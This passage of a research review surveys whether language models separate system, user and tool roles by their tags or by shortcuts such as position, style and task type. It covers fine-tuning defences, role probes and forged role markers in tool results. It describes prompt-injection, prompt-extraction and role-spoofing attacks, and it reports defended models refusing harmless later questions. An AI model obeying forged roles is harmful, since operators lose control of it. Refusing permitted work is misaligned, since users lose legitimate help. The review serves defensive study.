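Examples in which style and tag disagree, labelled by the tag, do help. The classifier must then also satisfy −3a + b = 1, and the only solution to both equations is a = 0 and b = 1. In principle, any share of such examples is enough, but the share determines how long the correction takes. If half the examples disagree, the style weight stays at zero. If 10 per cent do, the classifier first learns the 3-to-1 mixture and then unlearns it about 29 times more slowly. With 1 per cent, it unlearns the mixture about 280 times more slowly. The two eigenvalues of the matrix of average feature products set the speed of learning in each direction, and these factors are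 the ratios between them. A short training run can therefore keep the shortcut even when its data include examples that would eventually remove it.

Adding position as a third cue makes things worse. Suppose position is a feature of size 2 that agrees with the tag in every training example, including the added ones. The style weight still goes to zero, but position now gets a weight of 0.4 and the tag gets 0.2. Position then contributes 0.8 and the tag 0.2, so the model follows position whenever the two disagree.

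In this toy model, a feature's size loosely represents how easily a network can learn it. Real networks aren't linear, and the numbers are invented, so the model predicts a kind of failure but not how often it occurs.

### Training without attacks, testing with them

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models rely on other cues instead of the role tag. Security tests normally put the attack in the user's message in both training and testing, so a model can score well by recognizing attack phrases without using the role tag.

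An early experiment suggested that this risk was real. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. In the test, a system message told a bot to refuse certain requests, such as specific investment advice, and the user then made one. A sentence telling the bot to ignore the constraints appeared either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100 per cent of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74 per cent when it came from the system. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8 and 99.2 per cent, so the 26-point difference between the roles almost disappeared. A system message that sets a rule and then cancels it is odd, and refusing may be a sensible response, but training on a hierarchy should not make a model less sensitive to which role an instruction comes from.

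The main experiments used a stricter rule, under which the system message is always an instruction and the user's message is always data for it. If the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply is "Hypothetical". GPT-4 wrote user inputs that could pass for either data or instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the target replies after being told explicitly to treat those inputs as data. The resulting dataset has about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions and contains no attacks.

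They then fine-tuned the same Llama model, and later Gemma 2 9B, using LoRA on the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. The tests looked quite different from the training data. The system message told the model to act as a password checker, and the user tried either to extract the system prompt or to force the reply "Access Granted". The attacks came from Gandalf and TensorTrust, two online games about tricking language models.

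The table shows the percentage of attacks that the Llama model resisted. The last three columns are variants of the first fine-tuning run.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | First dataset | Delimiter embeddings also trained | Position gap added | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf, "ignore" | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
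| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

### Two shortcuts, one behind the other

The first dataset helped a great deal, but some easy attacks still succeeded, and Wang and colleagues read through them. In one, the system message asked the model to check for a password, and the user asked it to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and output the sentence if it was correct. The model output "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the model's training data, which always came from the system.

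One experiment tested whether the model was recognizing instructions by task type by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in the validation data. A model that uses the role tag should then carry out the other text. The tested model's outputs stayed largely the same, so the tag had little effect compared with the task type.

The fix was to add training examples with the contents swapped between roles, so that each kind of text appeared in both roles and the right answer depended on the role. Resistance to extraction rose from 33 to 96 per cent, and resistance to hijacking rose from 33 to 72 per cent.

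The swapped examples still contained another correlation, because the system message came first and contained only the key instruction. Real system prompts often open with general remarks, so the researchers inserted "You are an AI assistant" and sentences such as "Safeguard truth and accuracy" before the key instruction. This made the fine-tuned model much easier to attack. The same sentences had a smaller effect when placed after the key instruction, even though they added the same length to the system message.

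To see how this happened, they built an attack whose success they could measure from the model's scores for the first word of its reply. The system message asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the input contained a password, and the user's message tried to make the reply begin with some other word, such as "apple". With no extra sentences inserted, the model resisted every time. After the first insertions, it resisted less than half the time, and further sentences gradually lowered that rate.

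The meaning of the inserted sentences might have distracted the model, so two more experiments changed only the key instruction's distance from the start. One put meaningless filler, mostly line breaks, before the instruction. The other left the text unchanged and altered only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both, the farther the instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model privileged the earliest tokens and treated all later ones alike, whether they came from the system or the user.

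A model that uses the role tag, but only over a short range, could also fail in this way. The system header stands at the start of the text, so both experiments moved the key instruction away from its own tag as well as from the start. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) favours the position explanation, since its probes find that the model represents text less strongly as system text the further it is from the start, whatever its tag. For a developer with a long system prompt, the two failures would look much the same.

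Adding training examples with sentences inserted before the key instruction reduced this second weakness too. The swapped examples couldn't have done so, because each set of added examples breaks only the correlation it targets. Developers therefore have to discover each correlation before they can write examples that break it.

### Why didn't the delimiters win?

The system and user headers were present and correct in every example, yet the model relied on other cues. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens regardless of their content (the "attention sink"), so they already have strong mechanisms for marking the start of a text. Delimiters are rare in pretraining data, so the mechanisms for handling them may be weaker.

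One experiment tried to strengthen the delimiters by also training the embeddings of Llama's two header brackets. Scores moved by at most 3 points on Llama and 5 on Gemma. This is a weaker test of delimiters than it seems, because Llama uses the same two brackets for every role.

Later experiments suggest that the guess about weak delimiters is too broad. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) placed forged role markers in tool results and compared two encodings of the same characters. The attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points less often in three of four model families when the markers were encoded as ordinary text tokens instead of real special tokens. A delimiter can therefore have a strong effect just after it appears. Wang's failures involved instructions some distance from their header, with no forged boundary in between, so both results can be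 right.

Models may have particular trouble distinguishing system messages from user messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared identical text in system, user and assistant messages across 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal representations of the assistant version were distinct from those of the other two. Changing the label from user to system altered the next-token predictions only somewhat more than changing one ordinary word earlier in the prompt (by median factors of 1.2 to 2.9 across groups of models). Role tags can thus markedly affect a model's representations without separating system from user, the distinction an instruction hierarchy most needs.

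### Putting a gap between the roles

A stronger delimiter would still mark only the boundary. Wang and colleagues wanted a signal on every token and chose the position IDs, which each token has already. Their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Number the tokens of the system message as usual, starting from zero.
2. If the last system token has position k, give the first user token position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1.
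3. Continue counting normally within the user's message.
4. Fine-tune the model on examples numbered in this way, and use the same numbering when the model runs.

With a gap of d = 512, if the system message ends at position 8, the user message starts at position 521, with no tokens in between. In Llama, attention depends on the difference between two positions, so the gap adds 512 to the positional distance between every system token and every user token, while distances within each message stay the same. A user cannot forge the gap by typing, because the software that assembles the prompt assigns the position numbers.

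The size of the gap is tunable. Of five values tested between 64 and 1,024, 512 performed best on validation data for Llama and 256 for Gemma.

On the first dataset, the gap raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33 to 62 per cent, but its resistance to hijacking rose only from 33 to 37 per cent, and its score on the summarization attacks fell by 5 points. Gemma improved from 70 to 92 per cent on extraction and from 37 to 50 per cent on hijacking, and was already at 99 or 100 per cent on the other two attacks. Training on the swapped examples, with the position IDs unchanged, countered the task-type shortcut better than the gap did, matching or beating it on all four attacks against Llama.

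The gap helped more against the second shortcut. For models trained with swapped examples and tested with general sentences inserted before the key instruction, gaps of 256 and 512 both consistently beat the alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning on data that already contained such insertions.

### Is the gap free?

Wang and colleagues say the method improves robustness "for free" relative to ordinary fine-tuning. When users supplied ordinary correct or incorrect passwords, Llama's accuracy was 98 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 97 per cent with a gap of 256 and 96 per cent with a gap of 512. Gemma's accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The outputs also drifted no further from the original model's than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

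The remaining check measured how probable the fine-tuned model's answers to general instructions were under the original model. This is a doubtful measure of quality, and it can't show that fine-tuning did no harm, because on Gemma it ranked the original model last. The original model's own answers scored −82.7, far worse than the −35.8 and −37.4 of the models with gaps, probably because they were longer and longer texts have a lower total probability.

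*DRIP* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later compared the method, with a gap of 512, against its own defence and got much less favourable results. The separation score in the table is the share of cases in which a model obeys an instruction in the instruction section but not the same instruction in the data. The next two rows measure ordinary instruction following, and in the last row a lower figure is better.

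| Measure (per cent) | Llama 8B, undefended | Llama 8B, gap | Mistral 7B, undefended | Mistral 7B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 21.4 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
| IFEval, exact format instructions | 72.7 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins over reference answers | 85.4 | 53.4 | 86.4 | 74.3 |
| Successful attacks on a tool-using agent | 64.2 | 12.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 |

The gap reduced attacks on agents, but it barely changed the separation score, and general instruction following got much worse. It isn't clear how much of this the gap caused. StruQ, a defence that trains a model with new delimiters and no gap, scored 52.3 per cent on IFEval with Llama and 34.5 with Mistral in the same comparison, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused much of the decline. Worse instruction following also lowers the separation score, which rewards a model for following instructions where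 it should as well as for ignoring them where it shouldn't. The comparison was also run by researchers with a competing method, who had little reason to tune the gap carefully. Their results cast doubt on the claim that the gap has no downside, but they didn't repeat the swap or insertion tests, so the results don't affect the finding about shortcuts.

### Do larger hierarchy datasets avoid the problem?

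Wang's experiments used 2,300 examples, small adapters and two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. A company training a hierarchy into its main model has far more data and can change every weight. It also rarely discloses which system prompts it trained on, as *IHEval* (2025) points out, so an outsider usually can't tell which correlations the data contain.

Models trained specifically to resist prompt injection do use position as a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with the StruQ defence refused 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. Without the defence, the same model refused 0.5 and 4 per cent. They suggest this happens because attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt, so a late position predicts an attack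 as well as the attack's content does and is easier to detect.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe a dataset that OpenAI designed to discourage shortcuts. During reinforcement learning, a second model writes the conflicting low-priority message and keeps revising it against the current version of the model being trained. A short program grades each reply. A model could pass many of the exercises by refusing whenever it sees a password, so the dataset includes exercises with passwords that aren't secret, in which refusing fails. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, with gains even on kinds of conflict that were not in the training data. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71 to 66 per cent.

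Those precautions target refusal more than position or task type. The attack appears only in low-priority messages, which keeps the grading program reliable, but Wang objected to this arrangement. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages and from 0.83 to 0.95 on those between developer and user messages, but the score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. This may be a sign that the model relies on position and style, because system and developer messages both come early and sound alike. The conflicts in that test could also have been harder, or rarer in training.

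Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) build more directly on the swapped examples in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They wrote 99 instructions for processing text and paired them so that each instruction operates on the message containing the other. For instance, one pair combines a system instruction to wrap the user's message in tags with a user instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system's message. Each of the 9,544 pairs also appears with the roles reversed, so the type of task cannot predict which instruction should take priority. They report that OpenAI's dataset and a similar one from NVIDIA contain no conflicts of this kind.

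The measure of success was a model's performance under conflict divided by its performance without conflict. Training on the pairs raised this figure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, on benchmarks that looked nothing like the exercises. Adding the pairs to part of NVIDIA's data gave 18.0 and 10.5 points more than that data alone. These gains fit Wang's account of the task-type shortcut well. However, nobody trained a comparison model on the pairs without their reversals, so the gains could come from the new kind of conflict rather than from the reversals. The system message also comes first in every pair, so a model could still learn the position shortcut.

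Finished models depend heavily on position, but they don't always favour the earliest text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models in *Position, Role or Label?*, keeping the wording of conflicting instructions fixed while varying their order, their role and a typed label naming their source. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first one 72 to 95 per cent of the time. When each line had its own message, they followed the later one more often in 16 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. The Qwen models usually followed a later message over an operator's policy in the system message, whereas Wang's fine-tuned Llama did the reverse. That Llama was trained on data that rewarded following the first instruction, while ordinary chat rewards following the latest request, so both may use position as a shortcut, with the training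 data determining which position they favour.

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system over developer over user, mostly followed the operator's policy when they acted on either instruction, as they would if they had learned a hierarchy from the role. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues also put the same policy first in a user message, with a typed label saying that it came from the operator. Every model they tested, including gpt-oss, followed this typed version more often than the real system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

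## How models read typed imitations of roles and role markers

The tokenizer may convert a typed role marker into the real role token or split it into several ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a person reading the log can't tell which the model received. The model may also respond similarly to both.

### One string, two encodings

According to Zhan and colleagues, the text of Qwen3's turn-opening marker can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and whoever runs the tokenizer decides which. The serving program vLLM passes a marker typed inside a tool result to the model as the reserved token. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers splits it into ordinary tokens instead.

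Splitting forged markers cut attack success by at least 39 points in three of Zhan's four model families. It also lengthened the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens, which could change a model's behaviour on its own. As a control, Zhan kept the real tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the lengths matched. The extra tokens made almost no difference, so the drop came from losing the real tokens.

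In the fourth family, represented by Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers cut success by only 8 points. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and while reasoning it recognized the forged turn from the turn's text. Suppressing the reasoning widened the gap to 50 points. Deng and colleagues had earlier found no effect in the same model, but their measure was at its ceiling with either encoding (100.00 and 99.99 per cent).

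The Hugging Face option splits only tokens listed as special in a model's configuration file, so it can miss some role markers. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option does not split the tokens that mark the start and end of tool output. A developer could turn it on, see that typed user markers no longer become special tokens, and not notice that typed tool markers still do.

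### What sanitization removes

Sanitization means deleting or altering suspicious characters in untrusted text before it enters the prompt. It works well against exact copies of a marker, because a program only has to search for a fixed string. That search misses look-alikes, such as a slightly altered marker, a marker from another company's format, or a plain "User:" at the start of a line. A filter strict enough to catch everything that looks like a role label would also damage interviews, play scripts and articles about chat templates. This is a reason to test a defence on near-copies of its delimiters as well as exact ones, as StruQ does.

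Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested a form of sanitization that many applications apply without intending it as a defence. Handlebars is a templating language that inserts text into slots and, by default, escapes characters that have a special function in web pages. This escaping rewrites angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs of Markdown headings. It altered every ChatML and Llama 3 marker but left a third of the Llama 2 markers, and all "Human:" labels and Markdown headings, intact.

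The effect on models mostly fit this pattern. With imitation Llama 3 markers, GPT-4o mini followed an injected instruction in 56 per cent of trials when the text was raw and 12 per cent when it was escaped. With colon labels, it followed the instruction every time, whether or not the text was escaped. With role names in XML-style tags, escaping altered every tag but lowered the rate only from 94 to 75 per cent. The model may have recognized the altered tags, or the instruction may have worked without any marker, as it usually did on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the instruction.

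Rashidi's study is small, with 16 scenarios and mostly older models. It also put the developer's instructions in the same user message as the attack, behind the same kind of typed markers, so it did not test forged roles against developer instructions set apart by real role tokens.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer models with real role tokens around the forgery. When tool results imitated a user requesting a task, six frontier models carried it out 63 to 104 per cent as often as when the real user requested it, even though the tokenizer had split every typed marker. When the tool results passed through a standard data format, which restricted what the forger could insert, the ratio was still 83 to 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

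This result and the large effect of splitting in Zhan's experiment can both be true, because a real token can add a great deal to a weak imitation even if a strong one doesn't need it. Edelman and colleagues combined typed markers with wording that sounded like a user's, whereas Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block of text for each model family. The two studies also tested different models.

### A probe that could learn only from tags

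A model that obeys a user message forged in tool output might have registered the text's true role and disregarded it, or might never have represented the text as tool output. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tried to tell these cases apart with role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026).

A role probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn the style of each role instead of its tag. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from collections of web text and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. The content of a passage therefore gave no information about the correct label. The resulting training data came to about 1.28 million tokens for each model.

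They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression to the activations at each layer, using only the tokens of the passage and leaving out the tags. For a token with activation vector h, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r·h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s·h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and the vectors w and constants b are what the probe learns. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role a token's Userness. Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness work the same way, and CoTness is the probability for the chain of thought.

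Position could still have revealed the roles. In many templates, the reasoning comes inside the assistant's message, before the answer, so a passage in the answer slot starts later than one in the user slot. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put filler text of varying length into the reasoning slot and matching filler at the start of the sequence for the other roles.

### The same conversation under three sets of tags

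The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, including the model's reasoning. Under the correct tags, the reasoning averaged 85 per cent CoTness, while the user's words averaged 3 per cent and the assistant's 5 per cent. So the probe worked on conversations, although it had been trained only on web text.

Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags, which were the only thing the probe had learned to detect. The reasoning still averaged 83 per cent CoTness. When they put the whole conversation into a single user message, the reasoning again averaged 85 per cent CoTness, with only 2 per cent Userness. The results were similar for the assistant's words, which averaged 96 per cent Assistantness with correct tags and 92 per cent in each of the other two conditions.

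Small details of the format affected these readings. In gpt-oss-20b's template, the reasoning begins immediately after a marker, so its first word is a token without a leading space. The word "The" strongly raised CoTness in this form but not with a leading space.

For a broader test, they took 200 conversations with messages from real users and had each model write the replies, so that the assistant text was in that model's style. They then wrapped each conversation in tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an agent reads a web page containing a forged request. The table shows average readings from a middle layer, in per cent.

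| Model | User text in user tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Toolness | Assistant text in tool tags: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 | 85.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 | 93.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 | 90.4 |

If the tags had determined the readings, Userness in the second column would have been near zero and Toolness near 100. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models encode style and tags as the same feature, and that style affects it more. The pattern held from early to late layers.

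The tags did have some effect, which is easier to see in odds than in percentages. In gpt-oss-20b, the average Userness corresponds to odds of about 330 to 1 in user tags and 7 to 1 in tool tags. In the other three models, the odds fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many tokens, but they suggest that the other three models came closer to ignoring the tags than gpt-oss-20b did.

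### 212 framings of one command

A typed claim about who is speaking can also change a probe's reading. Ye and colleagues put the same command in web pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize, and framed it in 212 ways. Of these, 73 stated the source in plain words, 42 used message headers from 14 other models' chat formats, 67 used small variations on such headers, and 30 gave no role signal. They measured Userness over only the command's tokens, so any difference had to come from the surrounding text.

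Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent (about ten framings) by Userness. Those that attributed it to a tool clustered near the bottom. In 1,000 trials with randomly chosen framings, the agent complied 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the highest, and compliance rose almost steadily in between. The paper's own attack, which imitates a model's reasoning instead of a user, similarly succeeded more often when CoTness was higher.

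Framings with high Userness might succeed for some other reason, such as sounding more official. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that also included the role each framing declared:

log-odds of compliance = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if it declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

By this estimate, raising Userness by 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.8, whatever role the framing declares. But at the same Userness, the odds of compliance are still 2.3 times as high when the framing declares a user as when it declares an assistant, so Userness doesn't account for the whole effect of the declaration. The probe may be an imprecise measure, or the declaration may also influence the model in a way the probe doesn't detect. The experiment covers one model, one command and ten web pages.

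Typed claims about a source can also change a model's answers to factual questions. Laddha and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note attributed to a "verified source" supported wrong answers to trivia questions. In seven of the eight models tested, the note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of previously correct answers.

### A system message 100 tokens late

Position was the strongest cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system message, correctly tagged, at token 100. The untagged text at the beginning had a systemness of almost 100 per cent, whatever it was about. Systemness then declined with position, and the real system message scored about 5 per cent, much like the untagged text just before it.

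Ye and colleagues infer that position outweighs the tag for this role. This fits Wang's finding that fine-tuned models gave priority to the earliest tokens, but the test is unusual. OpenAI's format puts the system message first, so the model should have little experience with one that follows 100 tokens of untagged conversation. Ye and colleagues also note that system-prompt training differs between models and leave open whether the result applies to others.

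The readings helped to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user on 160 prompts from *Control Illusion* in which the system and user messages conflict. The ratio of Systemness to Userness, computed from the model's activations, reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the prompt. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the model follows the user gets a higher score than one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

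### Does the probe read the role?

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and that linear probes assume roles correspond to directions in activation space. If a model stored the true role in a more complicated form, a linear probe could miss it.

A more serious problem is that the probe is trained on web text but applied to conversations. Training on identical passages prevents the probe from using style to tell the roles apart, but it doesn't control how the probe responds to styles it has never seen. The vectors w capture how tags change the activations of web text. Text that sounds like reasoning could shift the activations in the same direction for a reason unrelated to who wrote it.

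The probe may be measuring the model's prediction of what comes next. After a tag that opens the chain of thought, a model should predict reasoning, even if the text so far is a web page about railways. After several sentences of actual reasoning, it should predict more reasoning, with or without a tag. A probe that measures this prediction would produce the same 85, 83 and 85 per cent, even if the model still represented the text as the user's elsewhere in its activations.

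Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it also identified roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. This test doesn't rule out probes that respond to style, which pass easily because style and tag agree in those conversations.

One useful experiment would be to train a new probe on text in many styles, with every style appearing under every tag. If the probe reliably recovered the true tag, the claim that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representations would be too strong. The problem would be that the model fails to use information it has. A second experiment would be to push the activations of a fixed command towards the user direction, without changing any words, and see whether compliance rises. This would test whether Userness itself causes compliance. The results from the 212 framings can't show this, because the framings changed Userness only by changing the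 surrounding text.

Two teams have since adapted the probes, mainly to detect attacks rather than to repeat the original tests. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, compared five detection methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout for each model. They call their use of the role probes exploratory because they measured the Systemness of injected text instead of its Userness.

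If the readings reflect how much authority a model gives to text, they should be higher for successful attacks than for failed ones, and they were on both models. The AUC for distinguishing successful attacks from harmless prompts was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks.

The choice of attacks could explain part of this. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful rewrites that presented the instruction as authoritative, and such wording might raise Systemness directly. These rewrites made up 41 per cent of the successful attacks on Gemma but 7 per cent on Qwen. The difference between successful and failed attacks was larger on Qwen, so the rewrites probably don't explain it, but other differences in wording or length might. A method that measures how far attention moves away from the trusted instruction did better on successful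 attacks, with an AUC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

Edelman and colleagues trained probes on single messages, in a similar way to Ye's, and chose the best of more than 100 configurations. They compared these with probes trained on whole artificial conversations. The conversation probes were better at detecting forged roles at a low rate of false alarms, and worked best when every message in the training conversations consisted of random tokens. Edelman and colleagues call the single-message probes an "inconsistent interpretability tool", which is a reason to treat the exact percentages from those probes with caution.

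### Asking the model who spoke

A simpler check is to ask the model instead of using a probe. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation, picked a short snippet that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

One version of the test used misleading content without false markers. The researchers merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one, so that a message from one role contained another role's words. In the other version, only the structure was misleading. The researchers filled every message with random web text and inserted typed role markers, using the style of marker that worked best for each model.

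Models made mistakes in both versions, but in different proportions. Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes with typed markers but hardly ever with misleading content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with typed markers alone. Ye's conclusion that style dominates may therefore not extend to every model. Edelman and colleagues add that a single model may use different cues in different contexts.

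In related tests with forged messages, two open models attributed part of a tool message to someone else exactly when that part was a forgery that had fooled them. This supports Ye's claim that the failure is one of perception, since a model that knew the source and obeyed anyway should have identified the source correctly. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models' answers are easy to manipulate. When the forged text was written with the question about its source in mind, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of it and Qwen3.5-27B only 25 per cent, but it still fooled both models.

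### Why training leaves the question open

Real role tokens are enough to track roles perfectly, and doing so doesn't require a large network. Edelman and colleagues prove this by constructing a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The first layer notes whether each token follows a real start marker or a typed imitation of one. The second layer looks for the most recent role name after a start marker, by giving each position j the attention score

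κj + β(n + s_real + η·s_fake)

The term κj gives more weight to later positions. At each position, n is 1 if the token is a role name such as "user" or "tool", s_real is 1 if a real start marker comes just before it, and s_fake is 1 if a typed imitation does. η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the imitation counts. When η = 0, the network always identifies the true role if the other parameters have suitable values. It treats a typed header the same as a real one when η = 1.

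In a conversation without typed imitations, s_fake is 0 everywhere, so η drops out of the score and gets no gradient from training on that conversation. A model can therefore track roles without error throughout its chat training and still treat typed imitations as real role markers afterwards. Real networks have no single number like η, but the same reasoning applies to any mechanism that affects the output only when a typed marker is present.

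Something other than clean chat data must then determine how a model responds to typed markers. Three explanations are plausible.

### Transcripts, role words and spelling

Models may learn typed role markers from the labelled transcripts and printed chat templates in their pretraining text. This would explain why headers from other companies' formats raised Userness in gpt-oss-20b, even though its chat training did not require them.

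Edelman and colleagues also trained a small transformer in stages that imitate this history. During pretraining, 10 per cent of the artificial conversations had typed markers and the rest had no markers. After the network learned a chat format with real role tokens, it resisted typed markers but not misleading content. Further training against misleading content fixed that weakness, but the network now followed typed markers. Neither later stage contained typed markers, so the network must have kept what it learned about them in pretraining.

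The role word may matter more than the markers around it. A typed imitation of a ChatML or Llama 3 header contains one part of the real header, the ordinary word "user". In Ye's framings, the declared role affected whether the command read as coming from a user. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues replaced the word "memory" in a tag with a nonsense word, the tag lost most of its effect. But the word can't be sufficient, because "user" occurs constantly in ordinary prose without starting a new turn. The model must also respond to something that makes the word look like part of a header.

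A third possibility is that the network represents a marker and its spelling similarly, so the ordinary tokens that spell the marker act as a weaker copy of it. Zhan and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing a real marker's input embedding with the mean of the embeddings of the tokens that spell it. The mean did not reproduce the marker's effect, though on Llama 3.1 the embedding of the nearest ordinary token did. A similar embedding can therefore have a similar effect, but a marker's spelling doesn't provide one. Instruction tuning also strengthened the preference for the real marker in every pair of base and tuned models they tested, so post-training seems to make the effects of the marker and its spelling differ more.

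The spelling explanation is the weakest of the three on this evidence. Qwen3-8B recognized forged markers from their text, but it did so by reasoning, which suggests that it had learned what the characters meant. It could have learned this from documentation or transcripts.

The other two explanations are harder to separate, because transcripts are also where a model would learn what "user" means at the start of a line. The table shows what each explanation predicts for experiments that change one thing at a time.

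| Change | If transcripts matter most | If the role word matters most | If spelling matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word in a familiar typed header | still marks a new turn, with no clear role | most of the effect disappears | little change |
| Familiar role word between invented brackets | much weaker | little change | much weaker |
| Header from another model's format | works if the format is common online | works if it contains a familiar role word | fails unless the spelling is close |
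| Base model tested before chat training | imitation already works | imitation already works, if the word does | no effect, because the real marker has no learned function yet |
| Pretraining without transcripts or chat documentation | most of the effect disappears | survives if other text teaches the word's meaning | little change |

Researchers could run the first four tests on existing open models, measuring compliance as well as Userness. The last test requires training a model from scratch, but they could start with the small transformer, which would take little compute to train. Removing the labelled tenth of its pretraining data would show whether typed markers still work after the final stage.

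None of these explanations would account for the effect of misleading content without markers, which seems to work through a different mechanism. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of forgery had completely fooled in their attribution test. Training against typed markers did not protect it against misleading content. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of typed marker, to 36.2 per cent at most, but did not help with imitations of Qwen's own format.

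## Changes to tokens, embeddings and training that mark roles more strongly

Some researchers have changed how a model receives role information, or trained it to make better use of its existing role tokens, instead of training it against one kind of forgery at a time.

### A header marks a role only once

In a Llama 3 conversation, only a message's header marks its role. The word "delete" has the same input embedding in a system message as in a web page, so the model has to attend back to a header to tell the two apart. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this signal is likely to fade in long contexts, such as when the model summarizes a novel, because so few tokens carry it.

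A simplified attention head shows the difficulty. Suppose it gives the header a score s and each of n other tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, the header's weight is

exp(s) / (exp(s) + n)

which reaches one half when s = ln n. With 100 other tokens, the header needs a score of 4.6, and with 10,000 it needs 9.2. A network can learn scores that high, but ordinary chat data gives it little reason to learn them for a role header.

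The software can instead mark every token with its role. Like the position gap that Wang and colleagues put between system and user messages, this mark reaches every token, however far the token is from the header, and users can't forge it by typing.

### Reserved tokens, a filter and matching training

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) still marks roles with delimiters, but makes them impossible to type and trains the model to respect them. An application sends its instruction and data separately to a front-end program, which joins them in the format of Alpaca, an instruction dataset that puts a heading such as "### instruction:" before each part. Five reserved tokens replace these headings: one for the hash marks, one for the colon, and one each for "instruction", "input" and "response".

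The front end deletes any text in the data that spells a reserved token, as well as any double hash marks. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into a new one.

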